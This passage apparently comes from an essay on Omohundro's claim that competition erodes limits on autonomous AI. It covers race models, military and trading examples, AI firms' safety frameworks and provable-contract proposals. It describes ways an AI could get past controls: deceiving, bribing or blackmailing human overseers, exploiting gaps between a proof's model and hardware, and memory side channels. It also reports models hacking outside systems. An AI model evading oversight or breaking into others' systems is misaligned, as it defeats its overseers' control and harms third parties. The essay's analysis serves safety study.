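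Gan measures the pressure by how much one more month of delay must reduce the cumulative hazard for a lab to accept the delay. Cumulative hazard is the monthly rate of danger added up over the whole period, and a 75% chance of catastrophe corresponds to a total of about 1.39. Under the common rule, the month must reduce the hazard by 0.0025, which reflects only the labs' preference for earlier profits. A racing lab requires a reduction of about 0.083, which consists of the same 0.0025, another 0.005 because each lab counts only a third of the danger it creates, and 0.075 because arriving earlier improves its chance of winning the market.

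Gan derived the last figure, 0.075, from an assumption that racing labs put half of their computing power into research. It is the strength of the contest needed to produce that share after the other two forces are counted. The 75% starting chance of catastrophe is also an assumption, taken from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The share of the extra risk that comes from the contest also depends on the order of the calculation. Removing the contest first closes 91% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule, but removing it second closes only 39%. If the chance of catastrophe starts at 25%, the figures are 69% and 20%.

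Two other results concern limits more directly. When one lab cuts its research almost to nothing, the other two reduce theirs from 50% of their computing power to 35%, and the risk falls only to 57%. When every lab must raise its safety research from 5% to 25% of its computing power, the racing labs respond by raising their other research to 75%. The risk falls to 54%, while the same requirement under a common rule would bring it to about 4%. Competitors can thus comply with a limit but offset part of its benefit by going faster.

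### People in a simulated race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in such a race. They recruited participants online, and 340 finished. Each played a company competing against one other. In every round, each player chose either safe development, which moved them one step forward, or unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more in that round whatever the other player chose. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 units of play money, worth £2.

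A winner who had chosen unsafe development could lose everything. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which they had done so, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Before the experiment, the researchers predicted that people would be more careful with a maximum of 90% than with 60%, and that their general taste for risk would predict their choices. The results supported neither prediction. Players chose unsafe development 56% of the time in both the 60% and 90% groups, and 64% of the time in the 10% group, which the researchers added later.

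The rules may explain why the size of the risk mattered so little. In a nine-round game, two players who always choose safe development each earn 59 units. If one of them makes a single unsafe choice, that player wins outright and has only a 10% chance of losing everything, even when the maximum risk is 90%. That player's expected payoff rises to about 99 units.

Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns, and the clearest was imitation. The odds of an unsafe choice were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had just made one. The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had chosen safe development in the previous round, each step a player was ahead reduced the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter, but this result was barely statistically significant, and only after adjusting for the player's first move. Among players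 who had just made an unsafe choice, the estimate is the opposite, with those further ahead more likely to make another.

Every participant had a rival, so the experiment can't show that competition caused the unsafe choices. Someone playing alone for the same rewards might have made them too. The risk also fell only on the winner, whereas a disaster in the models harms every competitor. The results do fit the idea that carelessness spreads from one competitor to another. Armstrong and colleagues imagine teams reaching a dangerous equilibrium this way, with each cutting its precautions a little in response to the other.

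### Is it in anyone's interest to race?

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue that no country gains by racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as the best humans at every cognitive task. Supporters of a race think of it as a prisoner's dilemma. Each side gets a payoff of 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. On these payoffs, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does.

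Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject these payoffs. They argue that racing makes several catastrophes more likely, including loss of control over the AI and a preventive war by a frightened rival, and that the winner may not gain lasting dominance. Suppose these dangers reduce the payoff from racing alone from 4 to 2. A country that expects its rival to hold back should now do the same, because holding back gives it 3 rather than 2, but a country that expects its rival to race may still do better by racing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that racing may be justified against an opponent who is certain to race. However, they think such certainty is implausible and that a country can influence its opponent's choice through cooperation or deterrence. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) add in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that China does not yet seem determined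 to race to superintelligence and that American haste could provoke it to do so.

This is a good argument against choosing to race, but it does less to weaken Omohundro's prediction that competitors will race. Governments and firms can race by mistake when each wrongly believes that the other has already started. The objection also concerns a contest for world dominance. A firm that speeds up its trading software faces no comparable danger, so it still has the same reasons to do it.

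If the size of the prize leads firms to neglect safety, sharing it should help. Bova and colleagues studied a "windfall clause", under which firms promise to give away part of any enormous profits from AI. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, this works like a reduction in enmity, because the loser has less to lose. Suppose a leader has a lead of 0.2 and enmity is 1. If the winner must give half its profits to causes, and the firms regard profits going to those causes as 40% as bad as a disaster, effective enmity falls to 0.625 and the leader's safety rises from 0.2 to 0.32.

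### Which limits competition wears down

Buyers often want safety, but in all these models it only slows a competitor down. An army needs a missile battery that does not shoot at its own aircraft, and a bank needs trading software that will not bankrupt it. A supplier who can offer such safety has an advantage.

In Tan's model, the decision to deploy depends on losses that fall only on the player who deploys, not on losses that hit both players. In the earlier example, if a failure also caused the deploying player a separate loss of 10, that player would wait until the AI was worth 3.75 instead of 1.25. Tan has in mind a regulator's penalty, but losing customers after an accident would have the same effect. This suggests that competition should favor limits that prevent losses to the developer or its customers, and weaken limits that mainly protect other people.

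Buyers also have to be able to notice a failure. If a system fails dangerously once in 10,000 missions, a buyer who watches 1,000 trials has about a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong. A supplier that spent a year removing the fault would have little evidence of the improvement to show buyers. Bova and colleagues cite 2019 work by Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, which found that AI firms have legal and economic incentives to cut corners on costly safety standards and compared these incentives with those in other industries.

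Competitors have reason to keep some of the limits that Omohundro proposed and less reason to keep others, and sometimes this differs between versions of the same limit. Commanders want to be able to recall a drone, so competition should favour an off switch that works on command. They have less use for one that halts the drone whenever a sensor reading looks odd, especially if an enemy can cause odd readings. An owner wants a cap on a program's spending, since the owner pays the bill, but gains nothing from a rule against borrowing strangers' idle computers unless the law makes the owner pay for that too. Tying software to specified hardware also has a commercial use, because it makes the software harder to steal.

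Competitors seem especially likely to loosen two limits. The first is keeping a human in the loop when speed decides the contest, because human review delays every engagement, while the mistakes it would catch may be rare. The second is Omohundro's rule that a system may improve itself only in ways that keep its other limits intact. Checking each improvement causes an immediate delay, but the harm it prevents may come much later and fall on people who never bought the system.

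## What has happened since 2014 to the pressure and to his remedy?

Omohundro expected armies to take people out of the loop mainly for speed, and American policy already makes an exception for fast attacks. Directive 3000.09, which the US Defense Department issued in November 2012 and revised in January 2023, allows autonomous weapons but requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which need not mean approving each shot. It also requires realistic testing, and senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. But this review is not required for supervised systems that defend a base or ship against attacks too fast or too large for people to handle. This exemption was made for systems like missile defence, Omohundro's favourite example. The deputy secretary can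 also waive the review for urgent military need.

The directive also depends on what counts as an autonomous weapon. Noah Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, observes that nobody can agree on the definition. Officials could therefore weaken the policy by reading the term narrowly, without changing the policy's text.

In Ukraine, radio jamming has probably done more than the need for speed to encourage autonomy. A drone that needs a pilot's signal often loses it near the target, so developers have added software that keeps following a target after the pilot has selected it. Kateryna Bondar (2025), in *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, estimated that autonomous navigation raises the share of drones that reach their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. At the midpoints of those ranges, an army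 needs about 1.3 drones per hit instead of 6.7, which gives it a strong reason to adopt the software. But jamming has also led both sides to fly drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which can't be jammed and keeps the pilot in control to the end.

The United States has since reorganised its forces around such weapons. In September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring military drone operations together (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). Two months later, the project's leaders set deadlines for establishing it (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). This is good evidence of demand for autonomy, but it doesn't show whether the weapons will have weaker limits.

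Presidents Trump and Xi discussed such limits in Shenzhen in November 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders wanted humans always involved in military decisions made with AI (Voice of America, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, November 2026). The two largest rivals may want the same limit, which counts against Omohundro's expectation that competition produces weakly constrained systems. But neither government put this agreement in a written statement, and "involved" could mean approving every strike or only writing the orders that a machine carries out.

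### A buyer that rejected limits

Anthropic, the developer of the language model Claude, lost its place in the US military's classified systems in 2026 because it would not drop two limits on the use of its models. In Amodei (2026), *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, the company's chief executive said that its contracts should continue to exclude mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets with no human in the loop. He thought that such weapons might eventually be critical for defence, but that current models were too unreliable to power them. The department insisted that the contracts allow "any lawful use" and threatened to label the company a supply chain risk. Anthropic received a letter confirming the label on 4 March, according to Amodei (2026), *Where things stand with the Department of War*.

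By September about 90% of the work had moved to competitors' models, an official told Vincent (2026) in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. The official said that military users found one replacement, xAI's Grok, "way faster". The department also requested "minimal refusal rates", according to records that The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit and that Biddle (2026) describes in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*.

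The department had applied the label under two laws, and the courts disagreed about it. In August a federal judge in California called one designation "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority cited the danger of "overly constrained" models shutting down unexpectedly and causing operations to fail (Reuters, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*). A commander could make the same complaint about Omohundro's rule that a system should halt whenever a reading falls outside tight bounds.

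The case supports the selection argument, because a supplier that kept its limits lost a large customer to its competitors. It is weaker evidence about arms races, because the department objected to a contractor restricting lawful uses and could have done so without a foreign rival. Amodei also wrote that, to his knowledge, the two exclusions had not slowed the military's adoption of Claude. Competition changed which models the military used, but it did not make Anthropic drop the exclusions, even at a cost the company estimated at billions of dollars.

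### Trading after the crashes

Omohundro's first example was high-frequency trading, in which computers were already making trades without human approval when he wrote. On 6 May 2010, in the "flash crash", US share indexes fell 5–6% within minutes and rebounded almost as quickly. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) responded with circuit breakers that halt trading in a share whose price moves too far within five minutes. In November 2010 it also adopted the market access rule, which requires brokers to check orders automatically for excessive size and obvious errors before they reach an exchange.

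In August 2012, Knight Capital, a large trading firm without adequate checks on its software, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. It had updated the software to join a new exchange programme that opened that morning, but had left old code on one of eight servers. At roughly $10 million a minute, a five-minute delay while someone worked out the problem would have cost $50 million, so a useful limit had to work at the speed of the machine. The SEC fined Knight $12 million in 2013, in its first case under the market access rule.

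These rules are evidence against the idea that competition must remove limits. They did not bring back human review or slow trading down. They apply to every broker, so none can legally gain an advantage by dropping them, and an automatic check delays an order far less than human review would. The European Union added similar requirements in 2018, including a way to cancel all of a firm's orders at once. In March 2020, market-wide circuit breakers stopped US share trading for 15 minutes on four days.

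Limits of this kind can cause problems themselves. On 24 August 2015 nearly 1,300 halts interrupted US trading and made it harder to price funds that hold many shares. Trading is also an easy case for such limits. Most of the programs follow set strategies, so they are less autonomous than the systems Omohundro feared. Regulators can also see the trades and punish the firms, whereas no regulator has authority over two hostile armies.

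### What AI companies did

AI companies now sell systems that are autonomous in Omohundro's sense. Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (December 2026) described OpenAI's personal agents, called Dots, which can browse the web, send email and make purchases through accounts the user connects. OpenAI launched them in September for its more expensive subscriptions and in December opened them to people paying $20 a month. They resemble the web-business programs Omohundro described in 2013, except that those would earn money for their designers, while a Dot does tasks for a customer.

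Some developers now account for competition in their safety frameworks, which set out the safeguards a model needs. In February 2025 Google DeepMind wrote that whether it used its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. In April 2025 OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* allowed the company to lower its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. In February 2026 Anthropic withdrew a pledge not to train more capable models unless it could guarantee adequate safeguards in advance. It argued that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful would set the pace.

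These documents are the most direct support for the step that Omohundro left out, because in them developers say that their limits depend on what rivals do. However, a developer that permits itself to loosen a limit has not necessarily done so, and OpenAI's conditions would take time to meet.

Anthropic also restricted a product. In April 2026 it gave its model Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, so that they could use its hacking ability to secure their software. Epoch AI (June 2026), in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, judged the model about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting software flaws. A developer with such a lead can be this cautious without falling behind, as the race model by Armstrong and colleagues predicts. In June, about two months after the restricted release, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general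 use. Its limits were milder, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

On 29 September 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. President Trump called the one-page document "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). It calls for four layers of controls and audits, including outside evaluators and independent board oversight. But it is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*), and Gan points out that it sets no penalties and no limit on speed. In Gan's model, the audits can make development safer, but they don't slow the race, because each company still gains as much from going faster.

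On the same day, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had ignored internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. This is nearly the whole sequence Omohundro feared, from a hurried developer to a system that breaks into other people's computers. But Basu does not say whether the executives ignored the warnings to keep up with a rival, and firms without close competitors have ignored warnings too.

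### The ten-year forecast

In February 2013 Omohundro expected people to be using very powerful autonomous systems within a decade or so. In 2023 the best-known AI products were chatbots that answered questions, so his date was too early if read strictly. By late 2026 agents were spending their users' money and models had broken into outside systems, so the forecast was about right if "or so" covers three or four years.

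Omohundro was less accurate about where the pressure would be strongest. He put military conflict first, but the most capable systems came from companies competing for customers, and the armed forces then bought them. One American official told Vincent that they got as much done in 20 minutes with Claude at home as in four hours on government systems, where they couldn't build agents. This is one anonymous remark about office work, and weapons may be further ahead, but it does not suggest a military that is removing people from every decision as fast as the technology allows.

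### From scaffolding to provable contracts

Omohundro's remedy, which he called the Safe-AI Scaffolding Strategy, was to build autonomous systems in a safer order rather than to stop developing them. He compared the process to building a stone arch, which is unstable until it is complete. Ancient builders laid the stones over a wooden form and removed the form once the arch could stand.

Omohundro proposed starting with limited AI systems. Their designers would model the hardware and programming environment mathematically, then prove that, within this model, the program uses only the hardware and resources it is allowed and shuts down when required. People would then use these systems to study human values and forms of government, and to construct safety proofs for more powerful systems with fewer limits. He also wanted a way to detect harmful systems before anyone deploys them. He accepted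 that this might require pervasive surveillance, but hoped it could be restricted to precisely defined dangers, leaving everything else private.

Omohundro wanted both proof that a system would obey its limits and a utility function that rewarded obeying them. A system that gains by escaping its limits will look for places where the mathematical model behind the proof is wrong. He kept the proof as well as the reward because the system might misunderstand a limit or fail to find an action that satisfies it.

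In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), Tegmark and Omohundro moved many of the limits from the AI to the equipment it uses. Under what they call a provable contract, secure hardware allows an action only after checking a proof that it meets a formal rule. A drone would need such a proof to take off, and a DNA synthesiser would need one to run. The AI can be untrustworthy and hard to understand, because the hardware checks only the proof. Tegmark and Omohundro still want people to write the rules, with help from AI.

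Suppose a shopping agent may spend at most $500 a month, and only with approved sellers. It has spent $350 and proposes to buy a coat for $120. It submits a proof that the seller is on the list and that the new total, $470, is within the limit, so the checker releases the money. If the coat were $160, the total would be $510, no valid proof would exist, and the payment could not go through however persuasive the agent was. But the agent could still buy the wrong coat, because the rule restricts only the seller and the monthly total.

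By 2025 Omohundro had come to oppose keeping a human in the loop. In *Regulating AGI*, he calls that arrangement ineffective and potentially dangerous, because people think too slowly to control complex AI and an AI could deceive, bribe or blackmail them. He proposes "Humans-Define-the-Loop" instead, in which people set the rules and machines enforce them. In 2013 he had said that competition would force developers to remove people. He now recommends removing them, provided that a checker takes their place. The market access rule for brokers already works roughly this way, although brokers use ordinary software and do not prove that each order is safe.

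### Does proof make limits cheap?

Proof used to be too slow for almost any competitive product. Programmers took 20 person-years to verify seL4, a small operating system kernel (the core program that controls a computer's hardware). Anthropic reported in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, in some cases after fixing bugs it found.

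The new proofs cover narrower properties than the seL4 proof, which showed that the kernel's code does everything its specification requires. One kind shows that single-threaded test programs built from a library for a certain type of chip cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. A program with such a proof could still spend too much money or refuse to shut down. The change is still large, because AI can now do much of the work that made proofs rare.

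Saving time may matter more than saving money. If 20 person-years cost $4 million and a firm sells a million copies, the proof adds $4 to the cost of each copy, which many buyers would pay. But a firm that updates its product every week can't wait years for each new proof, and an AI that writes proofs quickly could keep up.

Fast proof checking helps most where it replaces human approval. If a person takes 30 seconds to approve an action and a checker takes a thousandth of a second, a developer in a fast contest can use the checker without losing much time. The checker can also be simple. Omohundro mentions a 708-line program that checks proofs in Metamath, a formal language for mathematics. Finding the proofs takes much more work, and the AI would have to do it for every action. It might also fail to find a proof for a safe action, which the checker would then block. This would be a drawback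 for a buyer who wants minimal refusal rates.

Proving that a system obeys a limit does not remove the competitive disadvantage of obeying it. A program proven never to borrow strangers' idle computers is still at a disadvantage against a rival that borrows them. Proof can therefore preserve limits that competitors would drop because checking takes too long, but not those they would drop because the forbidden action is profitable.

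### What a proof leaves open

A proof applies to a mathematical model, and the physical machine may not match it. Omohundro cites an attack in which one program recovered a secret encryption key from another, supposedly separate program on the same computer by observing traces in the processor's memory. In his later essay he describes memory chips in which certain patterns of access flip bits that the program never touched. An AI could prove that its code avoids the known patterns, but no one can prove this for undiscovered patterns. For machines that act in the physical world, he hoped at best for strict bounds on the probability of failure.

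Someone must also write the rules that a checker enforces. Tegmark and Omohundro point out that it is easy to state formally that nobody can enter a computer without valid credentials, and they postpone requirements like "don't drive humanity extinct". Many military rules are also hard to formalise. A designer can define where a drone may fly with a list of coordinates, but a rule against attacking civilians needs a definition of what a civilian looks like in camera images. Omohundro admits that formalising safety rules for each field will take enormous effort. He hopes that AI can translate existing textbooks into formal language, and notes that the formal versions are usually four to ten times as long as the originals. However, a translation can be wrong, and a checker would then enforce the mistake.

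In *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2020) argues that people cannot fully control advanced AI. He concentrates on the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, and thinks that restricting its abilities is at best a temporary measure. He accepts that people can verify a simple program that plays noughts and crosses. Tegmark and Omohundro reply in effect that even a superintelligence cannot do what is provably impossible. Both positions can be right, because a proof rules out only what people thought to describe in it. Most of Omohundro's examples of competition are also far from Yampolskiy's worst case, and a partial guarantee for a missile battery or a trading program would still be worth having.

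The objection most closely tied to the race is that competitors may not adopt the remedy. Tegmark and Omohundro doubted that the regulations governments were drafting in 2023 could withstand competitive pressure, yet their own plan needs a global standard requiring every maker of sufficiently powerful hardware to ensure that the hardware won't run any program without a proof of safety. They compare this to drug approval, in which a company must satisfy a regulator before selling a drug. Rivals would still have to agree on the rule, but they would not need to trust each other's software, since each could check the proofs. Enforcement would also be easier because few companies make the most advanced chips. Small models are a harder problem because they run on phones and home graphics cards. Omohundro cites Meta's report that its open Llama models have been downloaded more than a billion times.
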